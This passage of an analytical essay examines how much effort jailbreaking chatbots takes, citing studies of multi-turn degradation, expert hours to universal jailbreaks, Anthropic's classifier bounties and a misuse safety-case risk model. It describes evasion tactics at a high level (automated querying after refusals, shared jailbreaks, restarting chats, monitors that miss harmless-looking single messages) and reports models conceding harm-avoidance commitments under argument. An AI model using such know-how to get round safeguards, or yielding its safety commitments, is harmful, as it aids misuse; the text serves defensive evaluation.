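*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested models with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that a stable commitment to avoiding harm is an illusion, and then gave them a counter-argument. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small moved back toward their original positions in about half the cases. Nemotron 3 Super, which had conceded least to the single message (23.6% of cases), conceded further in 31.6% and recovered in only 11.8%. It had little to recover because it had conceded so little, but its further concessions are a real deterioration in the model that ranked best on the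 single-turn test. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on whether a model had conceded in 77.6% of a validation sample, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Some newer models hold up better in conversation. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reply at the end of a friendly conversation of up to eight user messages with the same model's reply to the last request alone. Each request made sense without the earlier ones. A judge picked the better reply, so if conversation doesn't make a model worse, its conversation reply should win about 50% of the time. The conversation reply won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat. It won 53.2% for the small Qwen 3 8B, so doing as well in conversation as on a single request doesn't show that a model is strong.

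The most recent results, from September 2026, are worse. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 414 tasks either complete in one message or spread over several. Mean accuracy was 91.7% for single messages and 55.4% for conversations. It fell to 51.0% when the simulated user also asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing, and to 47.4% when the user proposed a change and then withdrew it. On programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 85% or above in every kind of conversation, but on database queries Luna dropped from 94.4% to 43.0%.

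That last figure may be unreliable, because five of the eight models scored either 42.1% or 43.0% on the database tasks in conversation, which means 45 or 46 correct out of 107. Models of such different sizes from five developers would not normally have such similar failure rates. Splitting up the information may have made some tasks unanswerable or caused scoring errors. The programming tasks show no such clustering, with losses ranging from zero to 32 points.

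The shop's owner can check b for his own chatbot more easily than q. He has real customers' long conversations, and he can have a new model write the last reply in each, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. If none of 3,000 such replies failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate at that point in a long conversation below 0.1% for customers like his current ones.

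## Does the effort an attack takes limit the risk?

A customer who can't get the shop's code word with one message has to invent a story, keep the conversation going and start again when the chatbot refuses. Most people who try a jailbreak for fun won't spend an afternoon on that. A chatbot that resists single prompts may therefore be safer in practice even if longer attacks work, because the extra effort makes many attackers give up. Worst-case success doesn't account for the effort the best attack takes.

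### Success as a function of effort

Let S(e) be the highest chance of success an attacker can reach with effort at most e. Effort can mean messages, hours, money or skill. If it means messages in one conversation, S is the same as v(T), which can't fall as the limit rises. If it means hours, the same chatbot has a different curve, because a person can take a week to write one message and a script can send a thousand in a few minutes.

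A single-turn test mostly tries prompts that other people invented, once each, and copying such a prompt takes an attacker a minute or two. The test therefore measures one point near the start of the curve. Suppose that point is accurate, and two chatbots each give the word to 0.1% of people who try for an hour. On the first chatbot, every further hour brings another 0.1% chance. On the second, the attacker learns from the refusals, and his chance doubles with each hour. The table gives the percentage of attackers who have succeeded after different lengths of time.

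| Hours spent | Steady chance | Doubling chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 23.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 72.2 |

A low chance of success in the first hour guarantees a low curve if the chance in any later hour can't be higher, whatever happened in between. The chance of success within n hours is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance in the first hour. This is the naive bound with hours in place of turns, and a test of the first hour can't show that its assumption holds either. The assumption probably holds for an attacker who only resends a prompt, since Biroli found diminishing returns from resending. It may not hold for an attacker who learns, or who gets the chatbot to make concessions that stay in the history.

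The number of attackers who give up matters less than how long the rest continue. Suppose 1,000 people attack the doubling chatbot, and 990 of them stop after an hour while ten go on for ten hours. The 990 get the word about once in total, and the ten get it about seven times in total. On the steady chatbot, the ten would get it 0.1 times in total on average.

A clean single-turn score doesn't even guarantee that the first hour is safe, as CYGNET showed when human testers broke it in half-hour attempts.

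### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its specialists need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that works across a range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The first system took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

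An attack counted as successful if the model complied with a high proportion of the requests. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. The institute also expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. That seems likely, but the comparison included only experts' times.

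Seven hours is also far from typical. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team (testers who act as attackers), puts the effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An owner also can't assume that a more capable model will take more effort to attack. In a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning the score explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance).

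In spring 2026 the institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would help with hacking. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn conversations where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards.

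### Bounty programmes

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, the filters that guard Claude against weapons requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first of these programmes, which tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and asked them to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in all.

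None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They say the estimate may be too high because participants reported their own hours.

The active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, and one person's hours are not independent trials. Counting each person as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the chance that a similar participant would succeed with similar effort. If every hour were an independent trial, the upper limit would be about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Neither limit applies to someone who keeps trying for 100 hours. The prototype was also too strict to use, since it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

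A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported results for four newer versions, including the one that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. This test had eight questions, and the top reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as *high-risk* if it answered more than five questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, and a universal jailbreak had to answer all eight.

| Classifier system | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal | Reported hours |
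|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 (mean, universal) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 (universal) |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 (mean, high-risk) |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 (high-risk) |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust. The results favor that conclusion, but a single finding is weak evidence. If the production version were no better than the last generation, there would be about a 12% chance of one finding or none in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards for the last two systems, which makes the comparison less direct.

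The single finding against the production version took its discoverer 30 hours, but all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The total is closer to the time an attacker should expect to spend, because he can't know beforehand whether he'll be the one who succeeds. For a developer with thousands of attackers, the total also matters more than the 30 hours, since many people who each try for a few hours may together produce one success. How likely that is depends on whether short efforts by many people can replace one long effort by a skilled person, which can't be determined from the published figures.

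No bounty participant had found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't give how many hours the testers spent.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on how many hours it takes to break, how much time attackers are willing to spend, and how much the model would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could combine these factors in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Its example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

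The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Red-team members try to get the model to answer them, using any messages they like and any number of conversations. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer then plots, for each member, the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards, and combines and extrapolates these curves. The calculation doesn't use a single-turn success rate.

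The curves then go into a model of the attackers. If N is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is

R = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer needs p(t) for three situations: without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant, and with the protected one. Experts estimate the first two. The third comes from the red team. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes time E(r), then

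p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

A novice with the protected assistant thus gets as far as he would have without safeguards, only later. The risk that the assistant adds is R for the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, which must be a misprint, since the added risk could then never be positive.)

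As a hypothetical example, suppose anyone who puts in the required time has a 20% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier has none. The work takes 60 days and 120 requests with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add 90 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers willing to spend them | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 3% | 0.3 |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 30% | 3.0 |
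| Protected assistant | 150 | 5% | 0.5 |

The unprotected assistant adds 2.7 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.2. In this case effort does limit the risk, and most of the benefit comes from people who give up.

The 90-day figure holds only if the attacker has to work for every request. If he finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it keeps working, the safeguards add less than half a day to a 60-day project, and the risk is almost as high as with the unprotected assistant. A fortyfold increase in expert hours can therefore make little difference to a patient attacker. It may still stop novices if they need months to find what an expert finds in a day.

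### The assumptions behind the estimate

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk.

E(r) will be too high unless the red team's members are more skilled than the novices on average, have at least the same resources, and have good reasons to try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying large rewards, excluding anyone who holds shares in the developer, and letting testers look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. Even then, the estimate covers only novices, and an expert or a well-funded group may have a much steeper curve.

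The model also assumes that the assistant changes only the time an attack takes, that the number of attempts is fixed, and that attempts are independent of each other. But attackers copy each other. If one posts a jailbreak online, many others can succeed with it, and more people may try.

Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak appearing and all safeguards failing. With their example parameters, the yearly risk would take three months to cross the developer's threshold, because novices need a long time to cause large-scale harm. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a warning, so the risk stays below the threshold. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people try. The result also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, so the red team has to keep working after release.

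Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify where a small number of requests can do significant harm. The shop's code word is an extreme example, because a single reply can reveal it and a month's warning is useless after the customer has read that reply.

### What makes attacks cheaper

When people share a jailbreak, the effort of finding it is spread across everyone who uses it. Seven hours of expert work spread over 1,000 users comes to 25 seconds each, plus the time to copy and paste. The institute's expert, for example, broke one system in 10 minutes after somebody else had done the work. Developers can reduce how long a shared jailbreak keeps working. When someone reports a jailbreak for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces the attack, adds a fix and tests again. Nobody can do this for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer no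 longer controls the copies.

Automation replaces a person's hours with computing time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team responded to a refusal by sending thousands of automated questions until the model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. In the Anthropic bounty for the production version, participants made about 114 attempts per estimated hour, which suggests some used scripts too. As attacking programs improve, an estimate in expert hours goes out of date even if the safeguards don't change. SEMA-Auto already had far more success against GPT-6 Astra than older attacks did.

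Developers can automate the search as well. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent computing time equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip looking for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed price of one dollar per hour, a novice with $30,000 could afford about 4% of that time. The search found universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it used to improve its filters, but others may remain. A cheap search can succeed where an expensive one failed if it starts from a better idea.

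### What makes attacks more expensive

Longer attacks give a monitor more chances to detect them, as they did in the filter tests by Gibbs and colleagues. If a filter independently flags each message from an attacker with probability 5%, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten messages and a 92% chance of flagging at least one of fifty. This advantage disappears if every message looks harmless by itself, so the monitor also needs to read messages together. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this, and participants found 2.2 times as many high-risk jailbreaks per attempt against the older filters as against it.

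OpenAI says it improved how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations, and it applies stricter treatment to accounts it considers higher risk. An attacker who opens a new chat after each refusal may therefore not get a clean start. OpenAI also reports that in its own hacking-related jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is more robust across longer trajectories. These refusal rates don't show how many hours an attacker would need.

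A ban sets an attacker back by the effort of getting a new account. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this effort separately, because constant bans would keep the red team from looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells a tester when he would have been banned and adds time to his score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks for a new account. The developer also needs expert judgement about methods that would be illegal for the team to try, such as using stolen identities. The shop's public chat window has no login, so a banned attacker only has to reload the page.

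A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the reply on Claude Opus 4, using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will end up with failed experiments. The large difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers can find others that reduce accuracy less.

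Some harms require many answers in a row. Based on their most successful participant, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer at 60% of the steps in a process and a partial one at the rest. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it assumes the steps are independent. With a universal jailbreak they aren't, because an attack that works at the first step probably works at the others.

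The code word has only one step, so the owner gets none of this protection. He can change the word every week, so that a customer who spends seven hours extracting it has less to gain or to share. But the customer could use the same approach on each new word, with almost no effort, until the owner finds that approach in his logs and blocks it.
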